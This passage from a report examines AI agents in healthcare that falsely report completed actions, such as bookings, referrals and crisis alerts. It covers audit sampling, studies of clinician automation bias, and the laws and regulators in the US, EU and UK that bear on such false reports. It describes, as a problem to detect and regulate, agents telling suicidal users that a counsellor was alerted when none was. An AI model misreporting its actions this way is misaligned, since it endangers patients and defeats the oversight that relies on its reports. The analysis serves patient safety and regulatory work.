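Suppose staff check n randomly chosen claims against the record and find none false. If the agent's true rate of false claims is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So staff can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 checks that find no false claims, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

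The calculation holds only if the sample is random and the agent stays the same, so the count starts again after a model update. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim. An auditor who spots half of them can rule out only rates above about 6/n.

Utah's trial of psychiatric refills by Legion Health is a real example of how much passing a threshold can establish. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The company can therefore pass the first stage with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%, whereas no disagreements would put the rate below 1.2%. The second stage allows nine disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

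Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the Doctronic trial, a second physician reviewed any renewal the first didn't approve. Fierce Healthcare reports that counting approval by either physician raised agreement with the AI's renewals from 91% to 97%. Part of the original shortfall was therefore disagreement between doctors.

An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence than a clean audit. About three months into that trial, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient who doesn't know a message was false has no reason to report it.

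### Rare actions with grave consequences

Sampling fails for crisis handoffs because there are too few of them. Suppose a service makes 100 a year. If staff audited all 100 and found none falsely reported, they could rule out only false-report rates above 3%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 30 years of clean audits, far longer than any model stays in use. If two of the 100 were falsely reported and staff audited a random ten, they would miss both 81% of the time.

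A later audit also can't help the person who was told to wait. It estimates a rate, which helps the service decide whether to keep using the agent. Only a check at the time can bring someone else into the chat, which is why, in the table, a named human must accept every handoff. This is practical because there are few handoffs. Reviewing 100 of them for ten minutes each takes about 17 hours a year, while the same review of 50,000 reminders would take more than 8,000 hours.

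Refills fall between the two. Doctronic plans to sample 10% of cases in its second phase. That is enough to reveal a common fault, but it would miss about nine in ten wrong renewals.

### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

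The worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much and neglect other evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult answers from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with faulty answers, since the overall scores include the three with sound answers.

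Showing sources beside an AI's answer can make people more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

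The numbers are small, and doctors who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. The finding still matters when designing an approval screen, where a server's success reply for an unsigned draft could be mistaken for proof.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion isn't always deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where it was hidden. The difference was small enough to be chance, and doctors evidently make many of the same mistakes unaided.

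Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

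The trial with real patients in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is more reassuring. Software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

All of these studies of doctors concern diagnosis, where a doctor can use her own knowledge to reject a bad answer. She can't use medical knowledge to confirm that an appointment is booked for Tuesday at 10. She has to check the clinic's schedule, which a program can do faster and for every claim. If the approval screen shows only the agent's report, her signature adds very little assurance that the report is true.

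### When approvals pile up

People are especially likely to skip independent checks when their attention is stretched, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work.

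In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was much the same with and without a time limit, but the errors tended to be larger under time pressure.

A hospital can calculate when it has more drafts than its clinicians can check carefully. *For the record* reports that editing an AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that pace, 100 drafts would take seven and a half hours, so a clinician who signs 100 a day while also seeing patients can't read them all with the same care.

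None of these experiments had clinicians approve a long queue of agents' actions. A hospital could test how well its staff do this by planting known false reports in the queue, where no patient can see them, and comparing how many staff catch early and late in a shift. It can also shorten the queue by having software settle every claim that a query can confirm and sending staff only the rest. Rejecting one of the remaining actions should take no more clicks than approving it.

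### Clinician, hospital or developer

Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, said health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control agents and answer for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Legal responsibility is partly a separate question from who should check the agents' work, since the party that pays for a mistake may not be the one best placed to catch it.

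Utah's trials began with the signing clinician checking the AI's work. This clinician knows the patient and can see, for example, that a refill makes no sense after last week's side effects, but can be rushed and usually can't see what happened on the server. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

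Groups that represent healthcare providers want developers to do more, and told the FDA that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association asked the agency for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers evaluate their tools after deployment (AHA, 2025). Evaluation costs money, so providers have an interest in developers doing it.

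The numbers still support their argument. A hospital with 100 crisis handoffs a year would need 30 years to reach 3,000 audits, but a developer that serves 50 such hospitals could pool 5,000 in one year if they all set up the agent the same way. The developer also knows when the model changes.

The developer is a weak checker because it profits from good results and often can't read the clinic's records. A company that charges for each successful booking shouldn't also certify that the booking succeeded. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing in its trial, and Utah has since started an independent review.

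The hospital or clinic is the natural choice to check individual claims because it holds the appointment book, the staff rota and the patient's phone number, and often writes the agent's instructions. A small clinic may lack the staff to build a check, but it could buy one from its record supplier or another company that didn't make the agent.

The American Medical Association also gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. For completion claims, it is sensible to divide the checks by what each party can see. Developers should measure how often the agent makes false claims, before release and after every update. The hospital should query its records for each claim and follow up with recipients who haven't answered. Clinicians should spend their time on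 what no query can settle, such as whether the referral letter mentions last month's suicide attempt. The hospital also has to name someone on each shift to receive warnings about contradicted claims, because the patient still goes without an appointment if nobody reads the warning.

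## What laws and regulators expect

Legislators wrote most of the relevant law for people who sign records and companies that sell medical products. Much of it is binding, but little of it was written for software that does a task and then reports on its own work. The rules aimed at AI agents are mostly non-binding guidance or proposals.

### Who answers for a false entry

Under the federal regulation 42 CFR 482.24, American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare must ensure that each medical record entry is complete, dated, timed and authenticated by "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service". To authenticate an entry is to vouch for it with a signature or an electronic equivalent.

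If an agent records "went through the safety plan", no person provided the service. A nurse could sign as the person who evaluated it, but only if she has read the transcript. An inspector would then know whom to ask about the entry, but her signature would not make it true. Berdahl and colleagues observed emergency doctors who were responsible for their notes, yet recordings often did not support what the notes said.

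The criminal law goes further but requires a guilty mind. Section 1035 of the federal criminal code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for materially false statements made in connection with the delivery of, or payment for, health care, including care covered by private insurance as well as public programmes. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted "knowingly and willfully". A worker who signs for a bedroom check she skipped may well meet that test, but nobody does if an agent wrote the entry and everyone who relied on it believed it.

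That gap is narrower than it looks. A clinician who signs an entry she knows to be false is not protected just because software drafted it. Neither is a manager who instructs an agent to tell every caller that a nurse has read their message, knowing that no nurse has.

The False Claims Act, the main civil law against overcharging the American government, has a lower threshold. A "claim" in this law is a request for payment. Someone acts knowingly under the Act if they know a claim is false, deliberately ignore the truth or recklessly disregard it, even if they don't intend to defraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

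Suppose a clinic bills Medicare for counselling sessions that its agent recorded but never held. In the first month this could be an honest mistake. If the clinic then audits the agent, finds that 7% of its reports are false, and keeps billing from them without checking, a court could reasonably call that reckless. Federal law also requires providers to return overpayments within 60 days of identifying them, with extra time for a prompt investigation, and keeping the money can lead to liability under the False Claims Act. An audit therefore creates duties for the clinic. A clinic that avoids auditing to escape those duties could still be liable, because deliberate ignorance is one of the three states of mind the Act covers.

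In England, Regulation 17 of the 2014 regulations on health and social care requires providers to keep an "accurate, complete and contemporaneous record" of each patient's care. This duty doesn't depend on intent, so an entry for a referral that was never sent falls short whether a nurse invented it, a template inserted it or an AI agent misread an error.

The Care Act 2014 also makes it a criminal offence for providers to supply false or misleading information. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent, but a provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. A hospital that never compared its agent's reports with the appointment book would struggle to use that defence. The offence applies only to information specified in regulations, mainly data returns about a provider's activity, so a single false note would be covered only if it fed into one of those returns.

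A separate English offence applies to care workers who wilfully neglect a patient. It covers skipping a check rather than falsely signing for it, and it also can be committed only by a person with the required state of mind.

Professional codes apply to individuals even when their records cause no loss to an insurer. The code of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, the British nursing regulator, requires nurses to complete records "accurately and without any falsification" and to act if they learn that someone else has not. The council can strike a nurse off its register for a breach. It has no such power over software or over unregistered support workers, who make many of the checks on English wards.

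### When the software made the statement

Under Utah's AI law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection statutes can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm had another cause or that nobody could have foreseen it.

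Neither law creates a new duty to check anything. A patient in California would still have to show that the clinic owed her a duty, broke it and harmed her as a result. Causation is likely to be the hardest to prove, because a patient who missed treatment after a false booking might have missed it anyway. The same uncertainty makes the harm hard to study.

In the best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate Jake Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. The airline's website chatbot had told him in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the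 airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot misstated a policy, not an action. Still, the reasoning applies readily to clinical services. A patient has no more reason than an airline passenger to suspect that one part of an organisation's software is less reliable than another, and is likely to rely more on "I have booked you" than on a general description of the rules.

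Patients can also challenge the record. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data, however the error arose. HIPAA lets American patients request an amendment, but the provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate. A patient whose notes say she missed an appointment that nobody booked would need the appointment log to prove the error, and the clinic holds that log.

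### The FDA's questions about agents

The FDA regulates software only if it is a medical device, which would include a chatbot intended to treat depression. American law excludes software for a health facility's administrative support, such as appointment scheduling. The FDA therefore does not regulate a ward agent that only books visits, even if a false booking leaves a suicidal patient without treatment.

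The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 leaves the cases in between open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain which functions of generative AI count as devices. The FDA also notes that some agentic systems may be devices and others not, but doesn't say which. It proposes no separate framework for these systems and asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

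The paper has no legal force. The FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. It also doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Binding or even formal policy may be far off. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency developed policy through decisions on individual products.

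Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sets out the paper's two risk scales in more detail. The first has four levels of activity:

- software that gives information without directing anyone
- software that directs someone towards an action
- software that acts under a health professional's supervision
- software that acts fully autonomously

Lenz compares this scale and the second, which covers the consequences of a wrong output, to the standard method of assessing device risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so an error is more likely to reach a patient.

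The second scale could cover a false completion claim quite well. "Maria has answered and is reading your messages" is an output, and relying on it when nobody is there could have severe consequences. The first scale fits less well because it rates what the software does. An agent that falsely says it sent an alert has taken no action to rate, and the danger is that someone believes it has. Regulators would have to rate the agent by the action it is meant to perform.

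### How the FDA might test an agent

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with a structured test of competence followed by confirmation in practice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the first stage, benchmarking, could test whether an agentic system plans and executes multistep tasks safely. The agency would evaluate the final device as a hospital would deploy it, not only the language model inside it. Whether an agent honestly reports that an action failed can depend on the wording of the server's reply, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

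Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several options for the second stage, clinical confirmation. The least demanding uses past data from real patients. Another is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live workflow without affecting care. Clinicians could also judge the outputs, or the company could run a prospective study. Lenz adds standardised patient interactions, which resemble tests of human doctors that use actors as patients.

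Some of these would miss false completion claims. An agent in shadow deployment can't be allowed to book real appointments, so its requests must either fail or be answered by test software. If that software always answers "success", the test has the same weakness as MedAgentBench, and the agent's reports can't be compared with anything. Standardised patients would work better, because a tester could ask for a booking while the clinic's server is refusing requests and then compare the agent's message with the appointment book.

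According to Arnold & Porter, the paper also raises the possibility that qualified independent bodies could run benchmarks, maintain test data or supply clinical judges. That would reduce the conflict of interest for a developer paid for each successful booking.

After release, the FDA might want periodic benchmarking, samples reviewed by clinicians and monitoring for declining performance. It asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Lenz is sceptical because the agency has suggested this before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to do it. For false completion claims, monitoring would be a poor reason to accept more uncertainty unless reviewers could see the system of record, because many false claims would look fine to a clinician sampling transcripts.

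Lenz's other, more basic objection is that the paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for software whose output varies, even though developers are supposed to derive their pass marks from those requirements. A requirement such as "no more than one false completion claim per 1,000 actions, measured against the appointment book" would be easier to write than one for clinical judgement. None of these summaries reports that the FDA has proposed a limit on false completion claims.

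### What the consultation and the mental-health meeting added

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts 26 numbered questions in the FDA's discussion paper. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Provider groups argued in their comments that developers should do more of the evaluation. The American Medical Association has separately argued for risk-based FDA oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

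According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had asked its outside advisers, the Digital Health Advisory Committee, about digital mental-health devices a year earlier, in November 2025. The committee's first meeting, in 2024, was about generative AI in devices generally. In 2025, the FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression, and then variations, such as making it available without a prescription.

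The committee can only advise, and the product was imaginary. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The scenario mainly shows where the FDA's power would begin. If a company sold such a device with a feature that alerts a clinician when a patient mentions suicide, the alert would be part of the device, and the agency could ask for evidence that it reaches the clinician. The agency couldn't ask the maker of a general chatbot for the same evidence if the chatbot wrote "I have alerted a clinician" without having any such feature, unless the chatbot's intended use made it a device.

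### Five state laws on mental-health chatbots

States have moved faster than the federal government. In 2025, Illinois, Nevada, Utah, California and New York passed laws on chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. None of these laws mentions false claims that an action was completed, so whether a chatbot would breach them by falsely saying "I have alerted someone" depends on how they are interpreted.

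| Law | Main duties | Would a false "I have alerted someone" breach it? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients | Not by itself, though the conversation around it may be illegal | State licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |
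| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or as able to provide professional mental-health care | Probably not, unless the program goes on to pose as the clinician | State regulators, up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, HB 452 | A mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks | Not by itself | State consumer-protection division, up to $2,500 per violation |
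| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must disclose AI where users could be misled, and keep a protocol that refers suicidal users to crisis services | Only if it replaces the referral or leaves the user believing a human is writing | Injured users, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses if higher |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, with regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human | Only if it replaces the referral or the reminders | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

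Illinois law comes closest to covering a ward or clinic's booking agent. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative work such as scheduling if they take full responsibility for its outputs. A therapist would therefore be responsible if her agent told a client about an appointment that didn't exist, but the law doesn't specify how she should check the agent's message.

California and New York have the most specific duties for a crisis, but a chatbot could meet both states' requirements while falsely claiming to have alerted someone. Suppose a user writes that he wants to die and the chatbot replies, "I've alerted a counsellor, who will be with you shortly. You can also call 988," when it has alerted no one. The reply contains the referral that both states require, but it also gives him a reason not to call, because he expects a counsellor. From July 2027, California operators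 must report each year how many such referrals they issued, a count that doesn't show how many users reached anyone.

If the chatbot gives only the false alert, the operator has probably broken the duty to refer. Under the present laws, a delay like the one before Zane Shamblin received a crisis line number would raise questions about the operator's protocol, but he died before either state's law took effect. A court would also have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion. California's definition is based on whether the software can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which is broad enough that a general-purpose chatbot could arguably qualify.

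The law covers a chatbot that pretends a human has taken over more clearly than one that falsely claims to have alerted a human. A chatbot that announces that a human is joining and then keeps writing as that human would violate the disclosure duties in several of these states. California's AB 489 also prohibits AI from implying that its care or advice comes from a licensed person. Saying "Our nurse is with you now" when no nurse is there would plausibly breach that law. A false "I have told our nurse" is harder to treat as a breach, because the advice still openly comes from the software.

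Another California law, AB 3030, requires AI-written patient messages to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human, but only if they concern clinical information rather than administrative matters such as scheduling. The message "You are booked for Tuesday at 10" therefore needs no notice, even when the appointment is itself the treatment, as with a therapy session.

### Consumer-protection law

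The general law against misleading customers probably reaches further than the chatbot laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, asks whether a statement was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and whether it was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

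The message "I have alerted someone" seems to satisfy both parts. A person in distress cannot see the company's alert queue, so it is reasonable for them to believe the message, and it bears directly on whether they call somebody else.

It is unclear whether a sentence generated by a language model counts as the company's own statement. Past cases mostly concern advertising. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled and agreed to pay $193,000. A company that advertises "our agent alerts your care team" without testing the claim would be in much the same position. The law is less settled when an agent falsely says, unprompted, that it has sent an alert, and no advertisement mentions such alerts. The Air Canada decision and Utah's statute both suggest the company would still be responsible.

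Enforcement has gaps too. Individuals can't sue under section 5, and the FTC has little power over nonprofit organisations, which run many American hospitals. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, with varying exemptions. An agency also tends to act on a pattern of complaints, and false alerts that nobody discovers don't produce complaints.

### Logging and oversight in the EU

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it is sold. The Act also lists specific uses as high-risk, including triaging patients in emergency care and ranking emergency calls. An agent that hands people in a suicidal crisis over to a human could fall into one of these groups, depending on its design, but a booking agent probably would not.

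Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Developers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Most false bookings would be discovered within that time, but a false referral could stay hidden for longer.

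The article requires a log of the system's operation. It doesn't require the log to come from a source the agent can't write to, or to include the final state of a hospital's database. A log that accurately recorded a request, a success reply and the message "I have referred you" could satisfy the article even if the referral were still a draft.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These requirements come closer to what a reviewer of agents' reports needs, but reviewers can use the power to override a false report only if they can tell that it is false.

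The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, has applied since August 2026 and also covers booking agents, but users who know that software wrote a message can still believe it.

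The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for an injured patient. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. A developer that keeps no record of what its agent did would therefore take a legal risk, even though no rule specifies exactly what to record.

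### The British approach

The UK has no general AI statute. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, which again excludes most booking software. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The NHS has two binding clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They cover many kinds of software besides medical devices. Each organisation must appoint a clinician responsible for safety, keep a log of hazards and explain in a safety case how it controls them.

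Such a log can easily include a false completion claim. The hazard is that a patient believes a referral exists when it doesn't, the cause is an unchecked message, and the control is a query before the message goes out. But the standards don't require a hospital to list this hazard, and a hospital that does list it may decide that staff training is enough of a control, though the evidence from bedroom checks suggests that it wouldn't be.

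In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England applies the same standards and expects clinicians to review the drafts. Review is sensible when the clinician has just held the consultation, but it helps less with a ward agent's message about another organisation's calendar, because the reviewer has no information beyond what the agent had.

### The AMA's four questions

With no federal rules in place, American professional bodies have begun to write guidance on agents. The AMA has no power to regulate AI, but its positions influence doctors, hospitals and legislators. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, writes that the AMA's October 2026 framework is based on the principle that agents may perform clinical functions only if evidence supports them and their performance stays high. The framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent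 may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the questions are also meant to guide decisions about liability and licensing.

This is a noticeable shift in emphasis within a few months. The AMA says it adopted policies at its 2026 annual meeting under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The October framework sets conditions under which an agent could be given some authority. The two are compatible if a physician remains in charge overall, but a hospital that read only one could make quite different plans from a hospital that read only the other.

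Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* also lists a requirement in the AMA's policies that clinical AI tools have transparent, auditable data on their safety and efficacy, and that they fall under the relevant rules on liability and documentation. Such data describe a tool's general performance. A doctor also needs to know when an agent has misreported a particular patient's referral, which can happen even if the agent's overall record is excellent.

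To answer these questions for the ward agent, a hospital would have to decide whether the agent may send a referral without a doctor's signature, whether it may do so for a patient at high risk of suicide, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Those decisions would be useful, but they would not show whether the agent had actually sent the referral.

Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the association followed at the end of October with a second framework on who should bear responsibility for "decisions, actions and failures" involving clinical AI. These positions would change liability only if legislators or courts adopted them.

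Liu and Liu, who sort agents into five levels of authority by how much they may do alone, come closer to a check on each action. They propose an "automation scope of practice", a document that records what an agent may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that ties each permission to evidence from the place where the agent works. If the conditions aren't met, the hospital would withhold the action, lower the agent's level or suspend it. A hospital could require, as one condition, that the checking program be able to query the system of record. An agent would then lose its permission to book whenever the program couldn't read the appointment book. Liu and Liu say their proposal still needs independent evaluation.

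### Does any rule require proof?

None of these rules requires a provider to show, with evidence from outside the agent, that an action the agent reported took place, though several make the provider or developer answerable if the report is false. This difference matters in practice because a duty to keep accurate records takes effect when somebody discovers an inaccuracy, and the danger of false referrals is largely that they go undiscovered.

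The nearest precedent for checking an AI agent's claimed actions is electronic visit verification, which checks home visits by human care workers in the United States. No equivalent exists for an agent that says it has made a referral, although the evidence would be far easier to collect and would not involve tracking anyone's movements. HIPAA's audit rule doesn't require hospitals to compare their logs with what an agent told a patient.

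A regulator could require providers to confirm in the system of record that an agent has changed a record before the patient reads that it has, or to tell the patient that the change is unconfirmed. Without the second option, small clinics with no access to another organisation's calendar couldn't comply, and some would stop telling patients anything.

A rule that named a technique could be out of date within a year, and a provider might consider its responsibility finished once a query passed, even if no human had opened the referral. Visit verification also shows how a narrow requirement can grow into surveillance once vendors and agencies interpret it. Existing instruments could still cover much of the problem without a new statute. NHS England could list false completion reports as a hazard that every safety case for an agent must address, and the FDA could include them in its benchmarks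 for agentic devices. For booking agents that no device regulator covers, a hospital can already write the requirement into its supplier's contract and pay for a booking only when it appears in the hospital's own appointment book.
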